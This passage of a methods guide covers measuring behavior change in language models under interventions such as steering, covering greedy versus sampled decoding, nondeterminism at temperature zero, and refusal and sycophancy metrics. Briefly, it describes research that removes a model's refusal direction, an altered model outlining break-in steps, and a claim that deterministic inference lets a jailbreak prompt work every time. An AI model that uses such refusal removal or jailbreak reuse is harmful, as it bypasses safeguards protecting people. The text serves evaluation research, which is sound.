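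One sample takes about as much compute as one greedy completion, so a tight budget is a reason to take one completion per prompt, but it doesn't determine whether that completion should be greedy or sampled. Reproducibility favors greedy decoding. Larsen found that a single run's verdict matched the verdict from five runs for 98.7% of prompts at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. However, greedy runs don't show what users would see at temperature 1.

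Burkert and colleagues compared their greedy scores with scores sampled at the default temperature, using about 600 items for each of five models. On both translation and a grammar test, the two averages were equivalent within 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four of the five models. This supports using greedy averages over hundreds of items, if that margin is acceptable. A before-and-after difference could be off by up to twice the margin if the errors in the two conditions had opposite signs.

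Greedy completions are also useful for regression testing, in which developers rerun a fixed set of prompts after every change to catch anything that has broken. Even with a single prompt, a changed output is a sign that something in the model, the prompt or the software is different. If a supposedly strong steering vector leaves the output identical, the developer should check that the code is applying the vector.

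To say that the system has become worse, though, is to make a claim about many prompts. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compares compressed versions of three models on tool-use tasks in Polish, with one temperature-zero run per task. Its main tests use 67 tasks, but these include ten pairs of "twins" with strongly correlated results, so the paper repeats its decisive comparisons on the 47 tasks outside those pairs. Extra greedy runs cannot make up for a shortage of prompts. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which presents a statistical test for degraded models, notes that rerunning a benchmark at temperature zero adds no statistical significance.

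The best reason to use greedy decoding is that the product runs at temperature zero. Users then receive the greedy completion, and Miller's objection to lowering the temperature doesn't apply. Burkert and colleagues argue that temperature zero suits translation, where users typically prefer faithful, consistent output to variety. If a program sends the same prompt every night, and greedy completions are repeatable, one completion with the intervention and one without show the intervention's full effect on the program's output.

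Most products receive different prompts from different users, so a claim about the product still needs testing on many prompts. Developers should also check that the product runs at temperature zero. Claude 5 Sonnet doesn't allow it, and neither do some of the reasoning models that Burkert and colleagues tested.

Törnberg and Schimmel found that greedy and sampled averages over many prompts agreed closely on the large effect in their experiment, though they had to run both to learn this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects to deterministic evaluation in general because it tests a single point on a much richer distribution, but this objection is too strong for such averages.

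### When one random sample is strong evidence

A single completion can be strong evidence about a rate if the researcher drew it at random and the behavior was very rare before the intervention. Suppose that a researcher has sampled a model 100,000 times on one prompt and found the behavior in 100 replies, a rate of 0.001. After the intervention, the researcher draws one sample, and it shows the behavior. If the rate is unchanged, this had a probability of 0.001. If the new rate is 0.5, it had a probability of 0.5. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio:

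0.5 / 0.001 = 500

The sample is 500 times as likely under a new rate of 0.5 as under the old rate. Someone who had put the odds at 10 to 1 against such an effect should now put them at 50 to 1 in favor.

The same sample is much less informative about the size of the increase, since it favors a new rate of 0.5 over a new rate of 0.1 by only 5 to 1. The evidence would also be weak if the behavior had already been common. With an old rate of 0.2, a sample that shows the behavior can favor a new rate over the old one by at most 5 to 1. A sample that doesn't show the behavior favors the old rate of 0.001 over a new rate of 0.5 by only about 2 to 1.

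### Why the calculation fails for a greedy completion

Greedy decoding shows the behavior on a given prompt either always or never, and it can be always even when the behavior rate is low. Jiang and colleagues got endlessly repetitive greedy completions from their DeepSeek model. A researcher who treated one of these as a random sample could badly overestimate how often users would see the problem.

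To calculate a likelihood ratio from a greedy completion, the researcher would need to know how often greedy completions show the behavior among prompts with a rate of 0.001 and among prompts with a rate of 0.5. Repeating the greedy run doesn't help, because the second run ideally reproduces the first. Two independent samples that both show the behavior would raise the ratio to 500 × 500 = 250,000.

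If a single token decides the behavior, success in a greedy completion can be stronger evidence than success in one random sample. When a model must answer with one of four letters, the top-ranked letter has a probability of at least 0.25. If that letter had a probability of 0.001 before the intervention, it has become at least 250 times as probable. For longer replies, the guaranteed minimum shrinks with each token the behavior depends on and soon becomes too small to be useful.

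Both kinds of evidence become weaker if the researcher chooses the prompt or the steering strength after seeing the results. Suppose the researcher draws one sample at each of 320 settings (32 layers with 10 strengths each) and reports one that shows the behavior. If steering does nothing, the probability of finding at least one such sample is 1 − 0.999³²⁰, or 0.27. If steering raises the rate to 0.5 at one setting and does nothing at the others, the probability is 0.64. The likelihood ratio falls from 500 to about 2.3.

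Searching for a changed greedy completion also tends to turn up near ties. If a researcher raises the steering strength in small steps and stops as soon as the answer changes, the token that decides the new answer is probably only slightly more likely than the one it replaced. Searching over prompts has a similar effect, because the prompts that flip most easily are those where two tokens were already almost tied. At the flip rates in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, someone who compared two greedy runs on 500 prompts would find roughly 5 to 20 changed refusal verdicts without any intervention.

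Researchers can avoid this by choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another. Al Ghussin and colleagues chose layer 26 on development data, but when they later tried other layers on the evaluation data, layer 2 did best for the same kind of question and prompt. The apparent best setting can therefore depend heavily on the data used to choose it.

Yang and colleagues tested up to 14 strengths for each method and chose the one with the best average score on their evaluation prompts, which they acknowledge may make the results somewhat optimistic. For most methods, that average covered 5,000 completions per strength, which limits how much luck could inflate the score. A researcher who picks the best of 14 strengths on a single prompt is more likely to choose one that scored well by chance.

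| Claim | Sufficient evidence | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The model can produce this output | One completion, greedy or sampled | Taking a greedy failure as proof that the original model could not produce it |
| This exact completion changed | A greedy pair that comes out the same when repeated, with everything else held fixed | Crediting the intervention with a difference that also appears between reruns |
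| The behavior became more frequent | Many samples from each condition; token probabilities if one token decides; or one random success if the old rate was very low | Treating a greedy completion as a random draw |
| The behavior is gone | Enough samples without the behavior to put a low upper limit on its rate | Inferring absence from one clean completion |
| The effect holds across prompts | Many prompts chosen in advance, with at least one completion each per condition | Generalizing from the prompt that showed the effect best |

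## Checking that a temperature-zero result repeats

The same model and prompt often produce different text at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

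All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The remaining differences came later in the text.

If a researcher had taken one of these completions as the "before" text, applied an intervention that did nothing, and generated an "after" text, the two texts would have differed at least 92% of the time, because no completion made up more than 7.8% of the runs.

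### Why greedy output varies

Computers store most numbers in a model as floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order of addition can therefore change the total. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, although the exact sum is zero.

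A model computes each logit through many long sums, so adding the terms in a different order can shift the logits slightly. This usually doesn't change the output of greedy decoding, because the most probable token stays ahead, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* gives the example of a sentence that begins "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny numerical change can put "butter" first, and every later token then depends on different text.

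Thinking Machines Lab found that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU) 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. A model's whole computation is also repeatable if the server receives exactly the same set of requests. The lab concluded that the order of addition does not change mainly because the GPU runs calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish, which is a common explanation.

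But a server rarely receives the same set of requests twice. To save time, it processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial results, which changes the order of addition. The number of other users' requests can therefore affect which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, though the text of those requests doesn't enter the reply.

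*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can also change a model's responses significantly. The paper finds the problem is worst for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain and a different answer.

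Temperature-zero outputs can differ because of changes in the prompt as well as arithmetic. *Dating the Model* (2026) examines system prompts that contain the current date without the evaluator's knowledge. When the researchers held the date fixed, repeated runs gave identical outputs. If an evaluator generates the "before" completion on Monday and the "after" completion on Tuesday, the date in the prompt may have changed along with the intervention.

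### Making the computation repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to keep the order of addition the same for every batch size. Its engineers rewrote the GPU programs for the three operations in a model that involve long sums: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens.

For matrix multiplication, they used one fixed procedure for all batch sizes, which was about 20% slower than the standard library. Attention was harder, because the order of addition also depends on how the server divides up a long text. The usual method chooses a number of pieces that keeps the processor busy, such as four pieces of 250 tokens for a text of 1,000. The new method fixes the piece size at 256 tokens, so the same text is split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many requests the server is handling.

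With these changes, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to attention. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another program for running models, adopted the same approach.

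An evaluator who runs an open-weight model can use such software, or can keep the hardware, software version and batches the same in both conditions. With the second option, a script that sends the same prompts in the same batches may give identical text on every rerun, even though a different batch size would change the result. Rerunning the script with another batch size is a better test.

Batch size can also differ between conditions by accident. For example, a researcher might run the original model on 32 prompts at a time but the steered model on one at a time, because the steering code handles only single prompts. Some of the differences in output would then come from the batch size. Running the steering code with the strength set to zero would give a cleaner baseline.

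### How much hosted models vary

Users of a hosted model can't control any of this. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have made them deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model repeated its outputs or accuracy from run to run on every task.

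The study's preprint, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), reports detailed results for these models, including GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x7B. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, and the researchers checked whether all ten replies were identical and whether all ten gave the same answer.

| Model and task | Questions with ten identical texts | Questions with ten identical answers | Correct in all ten runs | Correct in at least one run |
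|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, spotting humorous titles | 0% | 95.2% | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76.0% | 89.0% | 34.0% | 39.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 0% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 75.0% |

The abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance, which is the difference between the last two columns (72 points for Mixtral). Many of Mixtral's answers switched between right and wrong from run to run, but in any single run most of these switches cancelled out, so the overall score moved much less than the answers to individual questions. The gap therefore doesn't mean that one run scored 75% and another 3%, and Mixtral's median accuracy was 31.5%. A greedy pair covers only one question, so if its answer switches, no other question can offset the change.

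Longer outputs tended to agree less across repeated runs, both in the text and in the answer, probably in part because a longer text has more places where two tokens can be nearly tied. A greedy comparison of one-word answers is therefore more likely to repeat than a comparison of essays.

Atil and colleagues could only speculate about why results varied in the hosted systems, but when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without speed optimizations, the results were deterministic. This fits Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that the variation comes from how servers process requests.

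### Refusals at temperature zero

The October 2026 version of Larsen's refusal study covers four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each of the 876 harmful prompts five times at temperature zero, with different random seeds. Seeds don't affect greedy decoding, so the five runs should have been identical, but 4.9% of prompts received more than one label for Gemma 3 12B, 5.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 12.0% for Qwen 3 8B. At temperature 1, the share of prompts with more than one label ranged from 12.6% to 23.6%.

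The wording changed much more often than the label. All five greedy replies were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5. Larsen also found that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sometimes gave different labels to identical replies, which accounts for at least 9 of the 81 prompts whose labels changed for Qwen 2.5. Setting a judge's temperature to zero doesn't fully solve this. Tamba (2026) found in *Necessary but Not Sufficient* that the verdict still changed on one or two of seven borderline items.

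For Llama, a single greedy run matched the reference label 98.7% of the time. Larsen defined the reference as the majority label among five greedy runs, including the one being compared. If four of the five were refusals and one was compliance, the reference was "refusal" and a randomly chosen run matched it 80% of the time. The 98.7% is the average of such percentages over all prompts, so it measures how consistently greedy runs get the same label. It isn't evidence that one greedy completion is enough to learn how a model responds to a prompt.

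The figure therefore measures how well greedy runs agree with each other. A prompt whose greedy completion is always a refusal contributes 100% to the average, even if the model complies in 45% of samples at temperature 1. To find out whether greedy output represents sampled behavior, a researcher would have to compare its label with those of many samples from the same prompt at the temperature users get.

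Larsen's corresponding figure for temperature 1, 90.3%, has a related limitation. An intervention could move the refusal rate from 55% to 95% without changing the majority label.

### Should inference be deterministic?

Thinking Machines Lab treats nondeterminism as a bug that engineers should fix, both for reproducibility and because it can disrupt reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from their scores. The software that generates the answers usually computes slightly different probabilities from the software that updates the weights. In one experiment, training collapsed partway through when the researchers left this mismatch uncorrected, but went smoothly when both programs computed identical probabilities. A standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

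*Stochastic CHAOS* argues the opposite, that "deterministic inference kills" much of what makes language models useful. With only one reply per prompt, evaluators can't see a model's uncertainty or alternative lines of reasoning, and they easily miss rare dangerous outputs. The paper adds that determinism helps attackers, because a prompt that gets past a model's safety training once will work every time.

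The paper distinguishes three kinds of stability, which correspond to different claims about an intervention:

| Kind of stability | What stays the same between runs | Claim that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwise determinism | The exact output, down to the last bit | The intervention changed this exact completion |
| Distributional reproducibility | How often each outcome occurs over many samples | The intervention made the behavior more frequent |
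| Semantic stability | The meaning or result, even if the wording differs | The greedy reply changed from a refusal to compliance |

*Stochastic CHAOS* prioritizes distributional reproducibility and semantic stability, but accepts that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Most of the objections in *Stochastic CHAOS* are to greedy decoding or to drawing conclusions from one completion per prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's software makes the logits repeatable, but a researcher can still sample from them at temperature 1. If the researcher records the random seeds, the samples still vary, and anyone with the same setup can reproduce them. Such samples are better for judging an intervention than a single greedy completion or samples that nobody can regenerate.

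Repeating a greedy run many times shows where the near ties are, but it's a poor substitute for sampling because it doesn't estimate the behavior rate. In the Feynman example, "Queens" and "New" must have been close in probability for rounding to change their order. Samples at temperature 1 would therefore probably include both often, but the repeated greedy runs produced them in a ratio of 992 to 8. If one token has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, rounding errors will almost never reverse their order, although sampling would pick the second 30% of the time.

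### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Evaluators can't request greedy decoding with many recent models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should leave temperature, top-p and top-k (a limit on the number of candidate tokens) out of their requests, and some values cause an error. The same restrictions apply to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. On Amazon's service, Claude Fable 5.1 requires temperature to be 1.0 or unset and top-p to be 0.99 or unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page.

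OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". That setting is available on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. An evaluator could test Terra at temperature zero with reasoning turned off, but the result might not hold for users who leave it on.

These restrictions also rule out some alternatives to sampling. OpenAI's models return token probabilities only with reasoning turned off, so an evaluator can't read the probability of a one-token answer when reasoning is on. Pres and colleagues supplied the start of the reply when they had Llama 2 complete the sentence about a farsighted individual's choice of car, but Anthropic's newest models reject requests that do this.

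An evaluator can also sample without knowing it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. Someone who asks for temperature zero gets a normal-looking reply and may publish two random samples as greedy completions. Evaluators should check the documentation for both the model and the service they used to reach it before describing a result as greedy.

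### What an evaluator can do

If a hosted model accepts temperature zero, the evaluator can send each request several times in each condition, at different times of day, and report how often the text and the label repeated. Alternating between the conditions is safer than finishing one before starting the other. *Stochastic CHAOS* points out that providers may update a model without changing its name, and an update between the two conditions would look like an effect of the intervention.

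A few repeats will often miss infrequent changes. If a label differs in 10% of greedy runs, five runs will all agree 59% of the time. When repeated runs disagree, the evaluator should report the disagreement instead of choosing the completion that best illustrates the effect. For judge models, *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also recommends repeating the verdicts and averaging them, since a changed verdict often means that the judge had little preference between the two options.

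If the model doesn't accept a temperature, the evaluator has to sample under the settings the provider allows. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran the same task three times because GPT-5 has no temperature setting. The success rate was close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the 43 requirements. Three runs were enough to show that the average was stable but that the result for a single requirement could have been misleading.

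One advantage of sampling under fixed settings is that ordinary users of the service get replies under those settings too. But other settings can still change the distribution of replies. Claude Opus 5.5 uses medium reasoning effort by default and Claude Fable 5.2 uses high, so comparing them without setting the effort would mix the effect of the model with the effect of the effort level. Evaluators should set the effort, keep it the same in both conditions, and report it as they would once have reported the temperature.

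## Choosing a measure of behavior change

After choosing decoding settings, an evaluator has to decide what to measure in each condition. The measures that take the least compute use token probabilities and require no generated text, while the most complete ones compare whole sets of sampled replies. Some hosted models don't return token probabilities, which often limits the choice.

| Measure | Access needed | What it detects | What it misses |
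|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability difference between two fixed answers | Probabilities of both answers | Even a small shift in preference between the two | Every other answer |
| Summed probability of a set of tokens | Next-token probabilities | A shift toward any opening in the set | Other openings, and how the reply continues |
| Behavior rate | Sampled replies and a scorer | How often complete replies show the behavior | Differences of degree |
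| Mean and spread of a graded score | Sampled replies and a scorer that gives grades | Changes in strength and consistency | Anything the grading criteria leave out |
| Test of two whole sets of outputs | Sampled replies, sometimes token probabilities | Any difference that its measure of similarity picks up | Whether the difference is the intended one |

### Two fixed answers

A multiple-choice prompt lets a researcher compare the probabilities of an answer that shows the behavior (y⁺) and one that doesn't (y⁻):

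d(x) = log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)

The effect of an intervention is the value of d with the intervention minus its value without it. If each answer is a single token, one pass through the network per condition gives the exact value, with no within-prompt variance. Miller therefore prefers token probabilities to sampling for such questions.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, turned this comparison into a probability by applying the softmax to the two answers' logits (z⁺ and z⁻) alone:

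π(x) = exp(z⁺) / (exp(z⁺) + exp(z⁻))

Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal. Raj chose the steering layer and strength on one set of questions and tested them on another. Across 109 settings, π moved in the intended direction by an average of 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second, so choosing the settings on the first set barely inflated the result.

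Because π leaves out all other tokens, it can rise while both answers become rare. Suppose steering lowers the probability of "A" from 0.45 to 0.008 and that of "B" from 0.45 to 0.002. Then π rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although the model now starts its response with another token 99% of the time.

The difference between two answers' scores also doesn't show which score changed. Pres and colleagues therefore reported the two changes separately. They used open-ended prompts, each with a continuation that showed the behavior and one that didn't, and measured how steering changed each continuation's score, a rescaled log-likelihood. On the quarter of the continuations where the original model's preference was weakest, their myopia vector lowered the score of myopic continuations by 0.02 and that of farsighted ones by 0.05. The difference moved 0.03 in the intended direction, even though the steered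 model had become less likely to write the myopic continuations. GPT-4 wrote all the continuations, so Llama 2, the tested model, might rarely produce them.

### A set of tokens

Refusals can begin in several ways, so a fixed pair of answers doesn't cover them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, observed that each model starts most of its refusals with a few characteristic phrases. They collected the first tokens of these phrases in a set R and added up their probabilities at the start of the reply:

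P_refusal(x) = Σ P(t | x), summed over the tokens t in R

For Gemma, the set of refusal tokens contains only "I", from "I cannot". For Qwen, it contains the tokens that begin "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". Greedy decoding compares the probability of each wording separately, while this sum combines them.

Arditi and colleagues convert the sum to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, uses the same score because a refusal rate counts each reply only as a refusal or not, which hides smaller shifts in tendency. However, log-odds can make a tiny change in behavior look large. Raising the probability from 0.02 to 0.45 adds 3.69 to the log-odds and 430 refusals per 1,000 replies. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.004 also adds 3.69 to the log-odds, but only about four refusals per 1,000 replies.

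The choice of tokens matters too, since "I" can begin either a refusal or "I can help". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of whole phrases, such as "I cannot" and "I am an AI language model". This separates "I cannot" from "I can" but gives long phrases little weight. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a two-token phrase has a probability of 0.25 and a six-token phrase about 0.016.

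*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) divides the log-probability of the best-scoring phrase by the number of tokens. This makes languages easier to compare, but the result is no longer a probability and covers only one phrase.

A phrase's probability can also be far lower than the rate of the behavior it stands for. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" as a proxy for refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and fitted a simple model to predict this log-probability from the network's internal features. On one set of harmful prompts, the cutoff that best separated refused prompts from answered ones was a predicted log-probability of −27.95, which is a probability below one in a trillion. The model refused about 63% of these prompts. Such a proxy may help rank prompts, but it doesn't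 estimate how often the model refuses.

### When the text doesn't follow the token

Measures based on the first token assume that the rest of the reply agrees with it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested this on six instruction-tuned models with 414 opinion-survey questions, each in ten option orders. The most probable answer letter at the first token differed from the answer the model then wrote 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest.

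Many replies began with a phrase such as "Sure" or refused to answer. The first-token method compares only the listed options, so it picks one even when the model is about to write something else. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. One version of Mistral 7B, which had a mismatch rate of 10.2%, scored 53.6% by its written answers and 53.2% by its first tokens.

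A change of prompt can affect first-token probabilities and written answers very differently. With Llama 2 70B, the first-token method gave C as the answer to 32.1% of the survey questions when the prompt included an instruction to start with a single letter but no example. When Wang and colleagues added an example that ended in "Answer: C", that rose to about 85%. The written answers were spread more evenly over the options. A researcher who studied this prompt change using only token probabilities would have reported a large shift in the model's opinions that mostly didn't appear in its text.

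*Look at the Text* (2024) finds that written answers are also more robust to changes in the prompt, except in the one tested model whose first tokens and text agreed. These models are old, and how often the first token and the text disagree varies so much between models that evaluators should measure it on the model they are testing, with and without the intervention.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable first token a probability of 0.995 on grade-school math problems. Forcing the model to start with less probable tokens barely changed how often it solved the problems. An intervention could therefore change the first token almost every time with little effect on the model's success.

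Pres and colleagues found that the format of the question affected a model's corrigibility, its willingness to let people change it. Their system prompt told Llama 2 never to allow changes, and they added a steering vector that pushed it toward allowing them. When they asked the steered model to authorize a more formal tone and offered two lettered answers, it wrote "Yes, I authorize this change". Without the lettered answers, it replied that it couldn't change its tone "without proper authorization".

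Each answer was a single sample at temperature 1.0, so the steered model may sometimes agree to the open question and sometimes refuse the multiple-choice one. Pres and colleagues also print no unsteered replies for comparison. A consistent difference between the two formats would be a serious problem for evaluations of steering, which mostly use multiple-choice questions, as Braun notes.

Raj's later experiment is better evidence. Raj applied vectors that had worked on multiple-choice questions to 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviors, on all four models. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded how strongly each greedy reply showed the behavior, from 0 to 4, without being told which model or condition it came from. The average grades were:

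| Behavior | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Raj's steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. It could lower refusal but not raise it, and it increased hallucination in whichever direction Raj steered, possibly because any disturbance made the models less accurate.

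*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives more support to multiple-choice tests. The method that did best on multiple-choice questions also did best on most of the open-ended datasets, where GPT-4 graded replies from 1 to 10. But the paper's main measure is the difference in grades between steering toward a behavior and steering away from it. On that measure, Raj's refusal vectors would show a gain of 0.26, even though steering toward refusal left the grade below the unsteered level. Such comparisons should therefore include the unsteered condition too.

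### Scoring complete replies

The behavior rate, estimated as the share of sampled replies that the scorer counts as showing the behavior, avoids these problems because it uses the finished text. It needs no token probabilities and works for models that reason at length before answering. But the rate alone doesn't show why behavior changed. Larsen found the lowest rate of compliance with harmful requests (3.0%) at temperature 1.0, but suggests that the replies may have been less coherent rather than safer. Steering that damages a model's writing could lower compliance in the same way.

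Evaluators should count broken replies as a separate outcome. In Raj's open-ended test, 12 of 288 sets of three replies contained one that had not ended by the 4,096-token limit. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven when Raj steered it away from refusal and five when Raj steered it toward hallucination. Raj removed those sets before grading, so the grades don't reflect this side effect of steering.

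A graded score adds information about strength. For the grades s₁, …, s_K of K sampled replies, the mean and the spread (standard deviation) are:

mean = (s₁ + … + s_K) / K

spread = √( Σ (sₖ − mean)² / (K − 1) )

Suppose all ten replies to a prompt get a grade of 2 before an intervention, and afterward five get 0 and five get 4. The mean is 2 in both conditions, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 2.1, and half of the users now see the strongest form of the behavior.

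Part of the spread can come from the judge. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge model grade each of 30 replies five times at three temperatures. The average standard deviation among grades of the same reply was 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, but the correlation between the average grade and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. Random judge noise therefore distorts comparisons of spreads or individual replies more than comparisons of averages.

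### Errors in the scorer

Choosing a different scorer can change a result more than the intervention does. Wang and colleagues compared ways of working out which survey option a reply had chosen, using answers labeled by hand:

| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matching text strings | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, with no examples | 35% |
| Mistral 7B, with four examples in the prompt | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 80 labeled replies | 96% |
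| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 labeled replies | 99% |

Arditi and colleagues used two scorers to measure refusal and harmlessness separately, because a reply can have one without the other. One scorer searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" anywhere in the reply, and the other was a safety classifier. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one of their altered models explained that the Earth is round, which was harmless but contained no refusal phrase. Another said that it could not help with a break-in at a laboratory, then outlined the steps anyway. The phrase search counted this reply as a refusal, but the classifier correctly marked it as unsafe.

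The same scorer can also give different verdicts on the same reply. In June 2026, Tamba examined aisev, an open-source safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program called its judge model without setting a temperature, so the judge ran at the provider's default of 1.0. Borderline items switched between pass and fail across identical runs, with disagreement of up to about 50% over 20 runs. If a judge passes an item half the time, one verdict before an intervention and one after will differ half the time even if the intervention does nothing.

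Across 690 calls to models from two providers, setting the judge's temperature to zero made such switches rarer but didn't eliminate them. Tamba recommends that testing programs report, along with the scores, how often the judge gives different verdicts on the same input.

Random disagreement mostly adds noise, but systematic errors can distort the difference between conditions. Let s be the share of true cases that the scorer catches and f the share of other replies that it counts by mistake. With a true behavior rate r, the measured rate is:

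measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Suppose the behavior is refusal and the scorer catches 90% of refusals in both conditions.

| What the scorer does | True rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after | Measured rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks a difference | 2%, 12% | 10%, 10% | 11.6%, 19.6% |
| Invents a difference | 2%, 2% | 10%, 25% | 11.6%, 26.3% |
| Hides a difference | 2%, 12% | 10%, 1% | 11.6%, 11.7% |

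When the error rates stay the same, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by s − f, which is 0.8 here. A true difference of ten points is measured as eight, and a sixfold increase looks like a rise of about 70%. Steering that makes a model more apologetic could produce a false difference, because the model would write "I'm sorry" more often in replies that comply, and a phrase search would count those replies as refusals.

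To check for this, evaluators can label a random sample of replies from each condition by hand, without knowing which condition each came from, and estimate s and f separately. They can then solve the formula for the true rate:

r = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For the first row of the table, this gives (0.196 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.12. Raj hid the condition from the judge, which prevents deliberate favoritism but doesn't make the error rates equal. Raj also didn't check the judge's grades against human ones.

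### Comparing two whole sets of outputs

Some tests need no scorer because they ask whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. One way to express the distance between distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y)), summed over all completions y

The divergence is the average, over replies drawn from P, of the logarithm of each reply's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. If P refuses 90% of the time and Q 60%, and nothing else differs, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.4), or about 0.23. Identical distributions have a divergence of 0. Swapping P and Q gives 0.31, so researchers should state the direction. The divergence is infinite if P can produce a reply that Q cannot, which can happen when top-p sampling removes a token in only one condition.

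Calculating the KL divergence usually requires token probabilities with and without the intervention. Researchers often compute it for a single next token. Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal by removing a direction from the hidden state. They rejected any direction whose removal produced an average divergence of 0.1 or more on harmless prompts.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only samples. It relies on a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of two outputs. Let y and y′ be independent outputs from before the intervention, and z and z′ from after:

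MMD = average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(y, z)

If the intervention did nothing, outputs from different conditions are on average as similar as outputs from the same condition, and the MMD is 0. Suppose the kernel is 1 when two replies are both refusals or both non-refusals, and 0 otherwise. With refusal rates of 90% and 60%, the average kernel values are 0.82 and 0.52 within the conditions and 0.58 between them, so the MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

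The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to an AI agent's choice of tools, with a kernel that is 1 only if two samples have the same type of task and the same tool choice. With enough samples, this detects any difference in how often the agent chooses each tool, but no other differences in its behavior.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used MMD to check whether companies that host open-weight models serve the original version. They point out that the usual audits use greedy decoding on short-answer benchmarks, which checks only whether the most probable tokens match. Their kernel counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. They sampled continuations of up to 50 tokens, at temperature 1, for 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages.

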